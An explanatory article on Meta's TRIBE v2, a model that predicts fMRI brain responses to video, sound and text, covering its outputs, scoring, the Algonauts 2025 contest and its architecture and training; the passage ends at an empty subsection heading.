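# TRIBE v2, Meta's model for predicting human brain responses

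## What is TRIBE v2, and what does it predict?

TRIBE v2 is an artificial neural network that predicts how the human brain responds to video, sound and language. Given a film clip, a recording or a text, it estimates the activity that a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would detect in someone watching or listening. Meta released it on 26 March 2026. The name is short for "trimodal brain encoder", after the three kinds of input.

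TRIBE v2's developers work at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, where the neuroscientist Jean-Rémi King leads the Brain & AI team, according to The Decoder's *Meta Neuroscientist King*. Stéphane d'Ascoli is the first of eight authors on the accompanying paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026). The paper came out with the model in March, and a preprint dated 7 May 2026 followed.

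According to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), the release also included the code, an interactive demo and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the code needs to make predictions. All of it is under a CC BY-NC licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The practical barriers to using the model are low. A third-party model card, Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, recommends a single graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Users also have to request access to Llama 3.2, the Meta language model that handles the text input.

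Meta's most immediate reason for building TRIBE v2 was that every new brain experiment normally needs new volunteers and more hours in a scanner. With a good enough model, researchers could first test a hypothesis on predicted responses, which neuroscientists call in-silico experimentation. Meta also hopes to improve AI systems using findings about the brain, and to speed up the treatment of neurological disorders. In an interview for IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, King described a near future in which doctors catch such disorders earlier and depend less on expensive imaging machines.

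d'Ascoli and colleagues tested only the first of these aims, by rerunning known experiments in silico and comparing the results with real scans. They report no clinical results. Their data came from healthy volunteers, and the researchers list disease among the things the model does not yet cover. They also did not use the model to improve an AI system. Even for the first aim, the developers told IBM Think that any prediction still needs an experiment to test it.

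The paper puts more weight on a scientific problem. Neuroscience has advanced by studying one function at a time, with separate bodies of work linking motion, faces and written words to different patches of visual cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that these findings are hard to combine, and they offer a single model of responses across the whole brain as a remedy.

### What an fMRI scanner measures

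An fMRI scanner measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, rather than by detecting the electrical activity of neurons. When a brain region becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows into it, and the added oxygen slightly changes the blood's magnetic properties. The scanner detects this change, which researchers call the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

The BOLD signal depends on blood, so it is slow. It peaks about five seconds after a stimulus and takes several more to die away, whereas neurons fire on a scale of milliseconds. A face that appears on screen for one second therefore produces a long, low response, and in a film, where something new happens all the time, the responses overlap. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* explains that heartbeat, head movement and scanner artefacts also distort the signal. Researchers who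 want the typical response to a stimulus therefore average the scans of many people. Stronger magnets also give a clearer signal. Most of the recordings behind TRIBE v2 come from standard 3-tesla scanners, but one of the test collections comes from a 7-tesla machine.

A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres across, each containing many thousands of neurons. Researchers often project the voxels from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, onto a standard map of the cortical surface, whose points are called vertices. Each person's brain folds slightly differently, and the shared map lets researchers compare roughly the same spot in different people.

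### What comes out of the model

TRIBE v2 outputs a table of numbers. Each row covers one second and each column one place in the brain, so a single row is one predicted brain map. A two-minute clip yields 120 maps, and since each cortical map has 20,484 vertices, that makes about two and a half million numbers. d'Ascoli and colleagues also predict responses in 8,802 voxels in deeper structures such as the hippocampus and the amygdala.

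The predicted values are relative and have no absolute unit. Before training, the researchers rescaled the signal at each vertex within each scanning session, so a positive value means activity above that vertex's average and a negative value means activity below it. A value of 1 in visual cortex therefore does not mean the same amount of activity as a value of 1 in the frontal lobe.

According to the instructions in *TRIBE v2*, a public copy of Meta's code on GitHub, the program shifts its predictions back by five seconds to compensate for the slow blood response. The row for second 30 of a clip therefore estimates what a scanner would record at around second 35. That row also reflects more than one second of film, because the BOLD signal blurs events together and the model uses the surrounding stimulus.

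Published figures for the model's resolution differ. Meta advertised a 70-fold increase over similar models, and The Decoder reported an output of 70,000 voxels, against 1,000 for the first version of TRIBE. The May version of the paper gives 20,484 vertices and 8,802 voxels, or 29,286 locations in all. This smaller total, about 29 times the first version's 1,000 regions, is the one to use.

By default, TRIBE v2 predicts the brain responses of an "average" subject. The released model makes the same prediction for two people watching the same film, even if one finds it thrilling and the other dull, or only one has seen it before. The default output therefore doesn't represent any particular person's brain, though Meta's description of the model as a "digital twin of human neural activity" suggests that it does.

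The values in the table are predictions about blood oxygen, not thoughts, feelings or the firing of neurons. Even when the value is high in a region that tends to respond to stories of emotional pain, working out what a viewer feels requires a further inference. The model does not make that inference, and brain scans in general support it only weakly, because most regions take part in many different mental activities. d'Ascoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has no input for touch, smell or balance, and that it treats the brain as a passive observer that never decides or does anything.

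### Encoding, decoding and the mind-reading headlines

TRIBE v2 is an encoding model, which means it predicts brain activity from a stimulus. Given a photograph of a face, for example, it predicts a rise in activity in the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. A decoding model does the reverse, using recorded brain activity to predict what the person was seeing, hearing or trying to say. Meta works on decoding models too. *The Decoder* describes a FAIR system from 2025 that used non-invasive brain recordings to reconstruct the sentences people were typing, with up to 80 per cent accuracy. In June 2026, Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* presented the company's decoder Brain2Qwerty as a route to communication without surgery.

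The two directions are related. Given a recorded scan and a short list of candidate pictures, a researcher can run an encoding model on every candidate and pick the one whose predicted activity best fits the scan. Newer designs build both tasks into one system. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, uses a single vision-only network to predict responses, decode what a person perceived and fill in missing brain activity. Any kind of decoding still requires a recording of the person's brain.

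TRIBE v2 takes a film, an audio recording or a text as input. Running it involves no measurement of anyone's brain, so it does not read minds.

Press coverage in the spring of 2026 mostly followed Meta's description. Digital Watch's *Meta unveils TRIBE v2 brain modelling AI* repeated the phrase "digital twin", while the headline of Neuroscience News' *Meta's TRIBE AI* described the model as "decoding" brain activity, when it actually predicts it. The Decoder gave one of the fuller accounts and included the model's limitations. But both it and *Meta FAIR*, a short report on the German technology site Heise, repeated the other common error, that Meta trained the model on more than 700 people. Meta trained it on 25 and used the other 695 to test it. The mistake is easy to make because Meta's announcement cites "more than 700 healthy volunteers" without separating the two groups.

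Other coverage was more sceptical. IBM Think quoted two well-known neuroscientists, Konrad Kording and Karl Friston, who both warned against mistaking prediction for understanding. The Indian newspaper The Goan ran a commentary titled *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*.

### The linear tradition

Encoding models are much older than TRIBE v2, and nearly all of them have worked in the same simple way. A researcher first describes the stimulus in numbers. Today those numbers usually come from an AI model, which turns a word, sound or image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Inputs the model treats as similar get similar lists. Wav2Vec-Bert 2.0, the audio model inside TRIBE v2, represents each instant of sound with 1,024 numbers.

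The researcher then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that tracks the recorded signal. For a voxel $v$ at time $t$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} w_{v,k,i}\; x_i(t-k)$$

where $x_i(t-k)$ is the $i$-th number of the embedding $k$ seconds earlier and $w_{v,k,i}$ is the weight on it. The sum over $k$ is there because of the slow blood response: with a separate weight for every delay, the data can settle how long the lag is at each voxel. Statisticians call this a finite impulse response model. With thousands of weights per voxel and limited scanning time, an ordinary fit would latch on to noise, so researchers generally use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

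d'Ascoli and colleagues trace this line of work back to 2008. In that year Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted the brain activity that goes with the meanings of nouns, and Kendrick Kay and colleagues did similar work with natural photographs. Neural networks later took over the job of describing the stimulus. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that networks built to recognise objects could predict responses in the higher visual areas of primates. Alexander Huth and colleagues mapped the meanings of natural speech across the cortex in 2016, and from about 2019 researchers such as Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe fed in the internal representations of language models. King himself, with Charlotte Caucheteux, published one of the later studies of this kind in 2022.

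The method is appealing partly because a weighted sum can do little computing of its own. If it predicts a voxel well, the embedding must already contain the relevant information in a fairly direct form. However, the method misses any relation between embedding and brain that is not a weighted sum. d'Ascoli and colleagues count this as one of three weaknesses in the tradition. The other two are that most encoding models handle a single type of input and that researchers usually fit a separate model for every person and task.

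*The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Irani, 2024) had already noted that encoders for images typically learned from one person and one dataset at a time, which left them with very little data. It proposed an encoder that learns from many people and scanners together. d'Ascoli and colleagues name it as the earlier work closest to their own, though it covers only vision.

More recent evidence suggests that it was sensible to try to improve the step from embedding to brain. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 AI models on eight sets of brain recordings. Models with more pretraining predicted the brain better, but the benefit eventually levelled off. The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the mapping. Meta's team left the AI models that supply the embeddings unchanged and replaced the weighted sum with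 a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, fitted to many people at once. The study's results are consistent with that choice, though they concern visual cortex and may not carry over to language.

### How researchers score a prediction

To judge an encoding model, researchers play it a stimulus that it did not meet in training and compare the predicted signal with the recorded one. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, written $r$:

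$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction at time $t$, $y_t$ is the recorded value, and the bars mark averages over time. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two curves rise and fall together in exact proportion, and around 0 when they are unrelated. It does not depend on the size of the swings, so a prediction with swings half as large as the recorded ones can still score 1.

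d'Ascoli and colleagues compute this correlation for each person and each region of the brain, then average over all of them. That average is the encoding score.

The square of $r$ gives the share of the signal's variance, its ups and downs over time, that the prediction accounts for. This share is smaller than the correlation might suggest. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4 per cent of the variance, and one of 0.4 to 16 per cent. Squaring is only a rough guide for an encoding score, because the score is an average. If half the regions had a correlation of 0.4 and the other half 0, the score would be 0.2, but the average variance explained would be 8 per cent, not 4.

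Explaining 4 per cent of the variance in a single person's scan is better than it sounds, because much of the remaining 96 per cent comes from heartbeat, head movement and passing thoughts, which no model could predict from the film. Averaging the scans of many people cancels out much of this noise, so correlations rise. The first version of TRIBE won an international competition with a mean score of 0.2146 on the scans of four individuals, or roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the variance. TRIBE v2 reaches a correlation of nearly 0.4 on one dataset, but it is predicting the average response of everyone who watched the same films, so the gap between the two figures is a poor measure of how much the model improved.

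## How did the first version win the Algonauts 2025 competition?

The first TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 Challenge, a contest in predicting brain activity, by a small margin. Its closest rivals used much the same method. TRIBE's advantage probably came more from averaging the predictions of 1,000 separately trained copies of its network than from the network's design.

### The task

The Algonauts Project has run a contest every two years since 2019, at first with still images and short videos. For 2025 the organisers switched to films and television with sound and dialogue. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules.

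Contestants had to predict the fMRI recordings of four people who had each spent nearly 80 hours in a scanner watching the same material. The organisers supplied 65 of those hours as training data, mostly seasons one to six of the sitcom *Friends*. The rest was *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*. To keep the problem manageable, the organisers divided the brain into 1,000 parcels, patches that earlier research had marked out by their patterns of activity, and averaged the signal within each. A model had to predict that average for every parcel in each person every 1.49 seconds.

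For six months, teams could test their models as often as they liked on season seven of *Friends*, for which the organisers withheld the brain scans. The organisers instead based the final ranking on two hours of other footage, which they revealed only at the start of the last week. Another entrant's report, *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (2025), dates that week to 6–13 July 2025. Each team had ten attempts. The footage came from *Pulp Fiction*, the Japanese animation *Princess Mononoke*, the French-language series *Passe-partout*, the stick-figure cartoon *World of Tomorrow*, the wildlife series *Planet Earth* and *The Pawnshop*, a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

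Gifford and colleagues chose this test because models that do equally well on familiar material can perform differently on unfamiliar material. Their linear baseline scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the six new titles. They computed a Pearson correlation for each parcel, title and person, then averaged over parcels, titles and people in that order, so each title counted equally regardless of length.

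### The first TRIBE

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, took embeddings from three existing AI models, which they left unchanged: Llama 3.2 for the dialogue, Wav2Vec-Bert 2.0 for the soundtrack and V-JEPA 2, a Meta video model, for the picture. A transformer combined the three streams over stretches of about two and a half minutes. A final layer, with separate weights for each of the four people, then produced the 1,000 parcel values. TRIBE v2 keeps most of this design. The paper came out in July 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR included *TRIBE* in its 2026 programme.

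During training, the researchers randomly blanked out some of the inputs, always leaving at least one, so that the model would still work on a silent film or a podcast. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) suggests that this helped with the Chaplin film. Among the unfamiliar titles, TRIBE still scored lowest on that film, at 0.1686, and highest on *Pulp Fiction*, at 0.2604. It scored 0.3195 on the familiar material, season seven of *Friends*.

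The winning entry averaged the predictions of 1,000 such networks, a method called ensembling. Each network started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. The researchers also varied settings such as the error measure and the layers from which they took embeddings. Networks trained this way make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in the average.

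d'Ascoli and colleagues weighted the average separately for each parcel. If $\rho_{m,p}$ is the correlation that network $m$ achieves at parcel $p$ on recordings held back from training, its weight there is

$$w_{m,p} = \frac{\exp(\rho_{m,p}/0.3)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\rho_{j,p}/0.3)}$$

A network that predicts auditory cortex well therefore gets more weight there. With a divisor of 0.3, however, a network with a correlation of 0.35 at some parcel gets only about 1.4 times the weight of one with 0.25, so the result is close to a plain average.

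The researchers also retrained TRIBE with parts missing, a procedure called ablation, to find out what each part contributed.

| Version of TRIBE | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.22 |
| Audio only | 0.24 |
| Video only | 0.25 |
| Text and video (the best pair) | 0.30 |
| All three inputs | 0.31 |
| All three, trained on each person separately | 0.29 |
| All three, without the transformer | 0.23 |

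Adding a second type of input greatly improved the model's predictions, and adding a third helped only a little. The benefit of multiple inputs was greatest in areas that combine information from several senses, where the full model beat the best single-input model by up to 30 per cent. In primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, the video-only model did better than the full one.

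Removing the transformer, the part of TRIBE that passes information from one moment to the next, lowered the score to 0.23. This shows that the model needs some way to pass that information along, but not that it needs a transformer, since other entries did it by other means. These scores also appear to come from held-back sessions of the training material, so they don't show which parts helped on the six unfamiliar titles.

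Noise in the scans limits how well any model can score. The four volunteers had watched *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice, so the researchers could compare the two viewings to estimate the correlation a perfect model could achieve. TRIBE's correlation was, on average, 0.54 of that ceiling. Squaring this ratio gives roughly 30 per cent of the explainable variance, though d'Ascoli and colleagues describe it as 54 per cent.

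### A narrow win

TRIBE came first out of 263 teams. *VIBE* (Schad, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. Another Max Planck team came third and described its entry in *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies* (Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf, 2025). *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth-place entry, from the medical AI research group MedARC. The fifth-place team, from the University of Arkansas, published no report. The table gives the final scores. The volunteers keep their numbers from the original dataset, which included other volunteers.

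| | TRIBE (1st) | VIBE (2nd) | Eren and colleagues (3rd) | MedARC (4th) | Arkansas (5th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.2381 | 0.2353 | 0.2233 | 0.2295 | 0.2306 |
| Person 2 | 0.2105 | 0.2046 | 0.2072 | 0.2003 | 0.2010 |
| Person 3 | 0.2377 | 0.2268 | 0.2271 | 0.2300 | 0.2240 |
| Person 5 | 0.1720 | 0.1718 | 0.1798 | 0.1743 | 0.1662 |
| Mean | 0.2146 | 0.2096 | 0.2094 | 0.2085 | 0.2055 |

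d'Ascoli and colleagues call their margin substantial, because the gap between first and second (0.0050) is larger than the gap between second and fifth (0.0041). That is true, but both gaps are tiny next to the differences between people. TRIBE's own scores range from 0.1720 to 0.2381, a spread about 13 times its lead.

Every team had to predict the same four people, and all of them found person 5 hard, so the spread in scores doesn't by itself make the lead a fluke. Comparing the entries person by person is more informative. TRIBE beat VIBE on all four people, though by only 0.0002 on person 5, where two other entries beat both. Four people is also a very small sample. If two models were equally good and each person were a coin toss, one of the models would win all four about one time in eight.

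Outside researchers cannot run a proper significance test because the organisers' server returns only averaged scores and the leading teams have not released their predictions for each parcel (Bui, Vo and colleagues, 2026, *MultiFlow*).

Other results also suggest that the order could easily have been different. VIBE had won the earlier phase on *Friends* with 0.3198, against TRIBE's 0.3195. After the contest, Schad and colleagues fixed minor bugs, made improvements and reached 0.2125 on the unfamiliar films. Scotti and Tripathy, who were on the MedARC team, say they would have scored 0.2117 with one more hour. Bui and colleagues list a 50-model MedARC ensemble at 0.2171, above the winning score.

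The result places TRIBE among the best models of its time, but it can't show that TRIBE's design was better than VIBE's or MedARC's. It is much stronger evidence for the method the leading teams shared, because even the fifth-placed entry achieved about 93 per cent of TRIBE's improvement over the linear baseline.

### What the leading entries had in common

All the top teams with published reports used existing AI models to extract features from pictures, sound and language, and averaged the predictions of many trained networks. They differed mainly in how they combined the features and handled time.

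VIBE used two transformers, one to merge the features at each moment and another to relate moments to each other. It used features from seven models, more than twice as many as TRIBE, and one of them processed the whole transcript of a clip at once. Schad and colleagues also trained separate networks for visual cortex and for the default mode network, a set of regions that is active during story comprehension and inward thought.

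The other two designs were less like TRIBE. According to Scotti and Tripathy, Eren's team used recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence step by step, and averaged the outputs of 100 of them. The part of MedARC's model that the team trained had no transformer and no nonlinear steps. It slid a set of learned weights along the time axis and then took a weighted sum, so it was very similar to the linear baseline. MedARC's score was 0.006 lower than TRIBE's.

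Scotti and Tripathy conclude that "architecture didn't really matter" and that the averaging decided the winner. They have a stake in this, since theirs was the simplest design, but the evidence on averaging mostly supports them. Schad and colleagues measured what each choice added to VIBE's score on *Friends*. Averaging 20 networks added 0.011 to 0.012, using separate networks for two brain systems added 0.003 to 0.004, and letting the model use later parts of the film added about 0.002. In *MIRAGE*, Gocke, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf (2026) report that a single TRIBE network scored 0.196 on the unfamiliar films and the ensemble scored 0.215. That gain of 0.019 is nearly four times TRIBE's winning margin.

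It is less clear why TRIBE's ensemble did better than the others. Scotti and Tripathy credit the parcel-by-parcel weighting. But Schad and colleagues tried several weighted schemes, including one based on correlation, and none beat a plain average. TRIBE's weights were also close to equal. The variety of its networks seems a more likely explanation. VIBE's 20 networks differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training data, and adding more of them helped little. TRIBE's approach also took a lot of computing. If each network took the full day of training that d'Ascoli and colleagues report, 1,000 of them would need about 24,000 hours on one graphics processor. Schad and colleagues say that reproducing VIBE takes 60 hours on a newer processor.

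Bui and colleagues later retrained the three systems as single networks, all with the same ten feature models. On the unfamiliar films, the order reversed, with MedARC scoring 0.2054, VIBE 0.1968 and TRIBE 0.1705. As they acknowledge, this is not a fair ranking of the original designs, because TRIBE was built for three feature models. They also describe TRIBE as averaging its inputs, whereas its standard version concatenated them. The 0.196 from Gocke and colleagues is probably a better guide to how a single TRIBE network performs.

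### Later scores on the same films

The organisers kept the scoring server open after the contest, so researchers can score newer models on the same test. The best later result is from MIRAGE, which a group at the Swiss university EPFL published in May 2026. An ensemble of 15 MIRAGE networks scored 0.227, and a single network scored 0.217, slightly more than TRIBE's ensemble of a thousand networks.

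The comparison is fairly reliable because the people, films and scoring are the same. Later teams knew the films in advance and could submit as often as they wanted, but Gocke and colleagues chose the models for their ensemble using scores on season six of *Friends*. MIRAGE's lead over TRIBE is more than twice TRIBE's lead over VIBE, and it holds for all four people.

MIRAGE differs mainly in taking its features from one model, Qwen3-Omni, which processes text, sound and video together, rather than from a separate model for each. With the rest of the system held fixed, switching from separate to jointly processed features raised the score of a single network from 0.174 to 0.195. The remaining gain, to 0.217, came from letting the network learn which of Qwen3-Omni's 48 layers to use.

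Neither improvement was obvious from the 2025 results. TRIBE had won without a jointly trained model, and Schad and colleagues had found that adding features from Qwen2.5-Omni, which is jointly trained, barely improved VIBE's predictions for *Friends*. But that model was much smaller and older, and they used it alongside separate models rather than in place of them. The gain from choosing layers also suggests that "architecture didn't really matter" was too strong. Design can matter a lot for a single network, even if large ensembles hide some of the difference.

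MultiFlow, a model that Bui and colleagues published in October 2026, predicts a range of possible brain responses to the same film. Averaging five predictions drawn from one trained network gave a score of 0.2080, below TRIBE's ensemble but well above a single TRIBE network.

The contest entry was the first version of TRIBE, not TRIBE v2. In their TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues caption the results table "TRIBE v2 achieves the first place", but the table gives the 2025 entry's scores, and they correctly credit "an earlier iteration" in the main text.

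Gocke and colleagues ran the released TRIBE v2 on the six films, and it scored 0.116. They used its prediction for an average person, without fitting it to the four volunteers, and they describe the score as a lower bound. The data were also prepared differently. For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues removed slow drifts from the recordings, which had not been done for the contest data. Removing them lowers scores considerably, because the drifts can make a model look more accurate than it is.

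## How does the model turn a film clip into a predicted brain response?

TRIBE v2 first converts a clip into embeddings, using one existing AI model for the words, one for the sound and one for the picture. A transformer then relates each moment of the clip to the moments around it, and a final layer turns the result into a predicted response for every point on the cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained only the transformer and the simple layers on either side of it.

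The rest of this section explains how the system processes 100 seconds of a film with dialogue. The researchers trained the transformer on segments of this length, which are shorter than those used to train the first TRIBE.

### Embedding the words, sound and picture

All three streams run on the same clock, with one embedding every half-second. A 100-second clip therefore has 200 time steps.

To get a timed transcript, according to Brain Encoding Response Generator, the program extracts the video's soundtrack and runs WhisperX, a speech-recognition program that records when each word occurs. The language model Llama-3.2-3B then embeds each word using the 1,024 words before it as context, so "bank" gets a different embedding in a conversation about rivers than in one about loans. At 150 words a minute, 1,024 words cover nearly seven minutes of speech, so if the clip comes from the middle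 of a film, the text stream can carry information from long before the clip began. For each half-second, the program sums the embeddings of all the words that overlap it.

A user can also supply text without a recording. The program then converts the text to speech and transcribes the result, according to the instructions on GitHub. The prediction is therefore for someone listening to a synthetic voice rather than reading silently.

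Wav2Vec-Bert 2.0 processes the soundtrack in chunks of up to 60 seconds. It produces 50 embeddings per second of audio, which the researchers resample to two per second.

V-JEPA 2 Giant processes the visual part of the clip. For every half-second of the clip, it receives 64 frames from the preceding four seconds, so consecutive batches share seven-eighths of their frames. The model therefore processes about 12,800 frames for the clip, of which only about 1,600 are different. This repetition helps explain why the embedding stage takes so much computing.

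V-JEPA 2 divides the frames into small patches and produces an embedding for each one. Keeping them all would take too much memory, so d'Ascoli and colleagues average them into a single embedding. This discards most of the information about where things are in the picture, so a face on the left of the screen gives much the same average as the same face on the right. The researchers expect their predictions to be less accurate in early visual cortex, because neighbouring points there respond to neighbouring parts of the scene.

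### From thousands of numbers to 1,152

Each embedding model is a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own embedding. Early layers are usually closer to the raw sound or image, while later ones represent more abstract features. d'Ascoli and colleagues group the layers and average their embeddings within each group, which they say keeps both kinds of information.

The released model uses a narrower range of layers than that description suggests. Meta's settings file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, divides each network at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its depth, which gives two groups of layers and leaves out the first half of the network. Low-level detail reaches the transformer only if it is still present in the second half, which may be another disadvantage in predicting early sensory areas.

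*Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*, an outside developer's conversion of the weights on Hugging Face, lists the width of each stream. One layer group has 3,072 numbers for text, 1,024 for sound and 1,408 for video. Two groups have 6,144, 2,048 and 2,816.

A projector then reduces each stream to 384 numbers. For the text embedding $x_t$ at time step $t$, it computes

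$$z_t = W x_t + b$$

where $W$ is a table of 384 × 6,144 learned weights and $b$ is a list of 384 learned constants. The other two streams have their own tables. Each stream ends up with the same number of values, even though the text stream started with three times as many as the sound. The program then joins the three lists end to end, giving 1,152 numbers for every half-second.

Meta's code can also build projectors with several layers and nonlinear steps between them, but the released settings make each projector a single linear layer. *tribev2 0.0.4*, the Docs.rs documentation for an outside developer's version of the model in the programming language Rust, confirms this.

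### Relating one moment to another

Before the transformer, the program handles each half-second separately, apart from the context inside the embeddings. The transformer combines information across the whole 100 seconds. It has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, which are parallel units that mix information from different time steps.

Each head computes three lists from the numbers at time step $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that step $i$ gives to step $j$ depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

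$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists (144 in this model), and $o_i$ is the head's output for step $i$. The weights for each step add up to 1. With 200 steps, one head computes 40,000 weights, and the whole transformer has 64 heads. After the attention heads, each layer passes every time step through a small nonlinear network.

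Attention handles time more flexibly than linear models, which give each delay a fixed weight, because its weights depend on the content of the film. The model might give heavy weight to a remark from 40 seconds earlier when processing one line of dialogue, then use only the line itself when processing the next. Attention alone ignores order, so the researchers also add learned numbers that mark each position in the clip.

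The transformer's output still has two steps per second. The program averages each pair of neighbouring steps to get one step per second, and the final layer turns each averaged step into a brain map. The table shows the size of the data at each stage.

| Stage | Time steps × numbers per step |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 200 × 6,144 |
| Audio embeddings | 200 × 2,048 |
| Video embeddings | 200 × 2,816 |
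| Each stream after projection | 200 × 384 |
| Three streams joined | 200 × 1,152 |
| After the transformer | 200 × 1,152 |
| After averaging pairs | 100 × 1,152 |
| Predicted cortical activity | 100 × 20,484 |

The released code does the last two steps in the opposite order, according to Docs.rs. This doesn't change the result, because averaging two time steps before a linear layer gives the same output as averaging them after it.

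Meta's settings split longer films into consecutive 100-second windows that don't overlap, and the transformer processes each window separately. If a plot twist depends on a scene from five minutes earlier, that scene can affect the prediction only through the text embeddings, and only if the characters talked about it.

### Information from later in the film

TRIBE v2's prediction for a given moment can depend on what comes later in the clip, even though a viewer's brain cannot respond to a scene that has not yet appeared. d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that one reason is that Wav2Vec-Bert 2.0 processes each chunk of sound in both directions, so the embedding for second 10 may contain information from second 50. They note that the text and video embeddings contain information only from the past.

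The transformer also lets each time step draw on the whole window, and this affects all three streams. The settings on Hugging Face switch off the "causal" option, which would have limited each step to earlier ones.

Some of this is harmless, because the prediction for second 30 of the film estimates a scan taken at about second 35, when the viewer has already seen five more seconds. But the viewer has not yet seen anything after second 35.

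The model's tests are still fair even though it uses later parts of the film, because it never receives the brain recordings it has to predict. The effect on accuracy may also be small. The runner-up in the 2025 contest gained only about 0.002 from using later parts of the film, though its design was different. Using them is a bigger problem for researchers who want to study anticipation. If predicted activity rises before a door slams, the cause may be the slam itself, which was already in the input. The design also rules out accurate live prediction, because the later part of the window would be missing.

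### One output layer per person

People's brains respond differently to the same film, so d'Ascoli and colleagues give each of the 25 people in the training data a separate final layer. All 25 share one transformer, and each person's layer converts the 1,152 numbers it outputs into predicted activity at that person's 20,484 vertices.

The transformer learns from all 25 people's data, and only the last step has to learn from one person's data alone. This design assumes that people share the same underlying responses to a film but differ in how those responses are spread over the cortex.

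A new person has no personal layer, so the researchers added a 26th for an "unseen subject". During training, the transformer's output goes through this shared layer instead of the personal one with probability 0.1. The shared layer must then predict many people's scans without information about whose scan it is.

The best it can do is to predict an average. Suppose $n$ people watch the same scene and their responses at one vertex are $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The single prediction $\hat{y}$ with the smallest total squared error is their mean:

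$$\frac{d}{d\hat{y}} \sum_{s=1}^{n} (\hat{y} - y_s)^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} y_s$$

This is why the model can estimate a group response with no data from the group. But only four of the 25 people saw films with dialogue, and those four account for about 60 per cent of the scanning hours. For a film clip, the "average" person is therefore probably close to an average of those four. Meta's code includes a tool for weighting people differently, which may even out their influence on the rest of the model, but it can't make up for the lack of data on how the other 21 respond to such films.

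### Training

During training, the program compares its predictions with real scans and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To allow for the five-second delay in the blood response, it pairs scans from seconds 0 to 100 with the film from seconds −5 to 95. This shift is the same everywhere in the brain, but the response lasts several seconds and its timing varies between regions, so the transformer has to learn those details from the data.

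d'Ascoli and colleagues use the mean squared error as the measure to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} (\hat{y}_{t,v} - y_{t,v})^2$$

where $T$ is the number of seconds and $V$ the number of vertices. This choice affects how to read the output. The recorded signals have a variance of about 1 after rescaling. If a prediction has correlation $r$ with such a signal, its squared error is smallest when its swings are $r$ times as large as the real ones, and the error is then $1 - r^2$. A well-trained model should therefore produce small swings wherever it predicts poorly. If the predicted activity in the frontal lobe looks faint next to that in auditory cortex, the reason may be that the frontal lobe is harder to predict, rather than that the film activates it less.

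As with the first TRIBE, the researchers use modality dropout, which blanks out some of the inputs at random to discourage the model from depending on a single stream. Each stream has a 0.3 probability of being dropped, and the program draws again if all three would be dropped. The model therefore receives all three streams in about 35 per cent of cases, two in about 45 per cent and one in about 19 per cent. The released settings switch off the more common kinds of dropout, which blank out individual numbers inside a network.

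The model trains for up to 15 passes through the data using AdamW, a standard method that sizes each weight's adjustments based on the recent history of its errors. The learning rate, which scales every adjustment, rises to 0.0001 over the first tenth of training and then gradually falls. The researchers set aside about 10 per cent of the films and stories for validation and stop training early if the correlation on that material no longer improves.

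Nearly all the computing goes into extracting the embeddings, which took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, or 3,072 processor-hours. The researchers saved the results to disk, and training the brain model then took about a day on one V100, less than 1 per cent of the total computing. In the tests on Docs.rs, the graphics processor of an Apple M4 Pro ran the trained brain model in well under a tenth of a second once the embeddings were ready.

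### Fine-tuning for a new person

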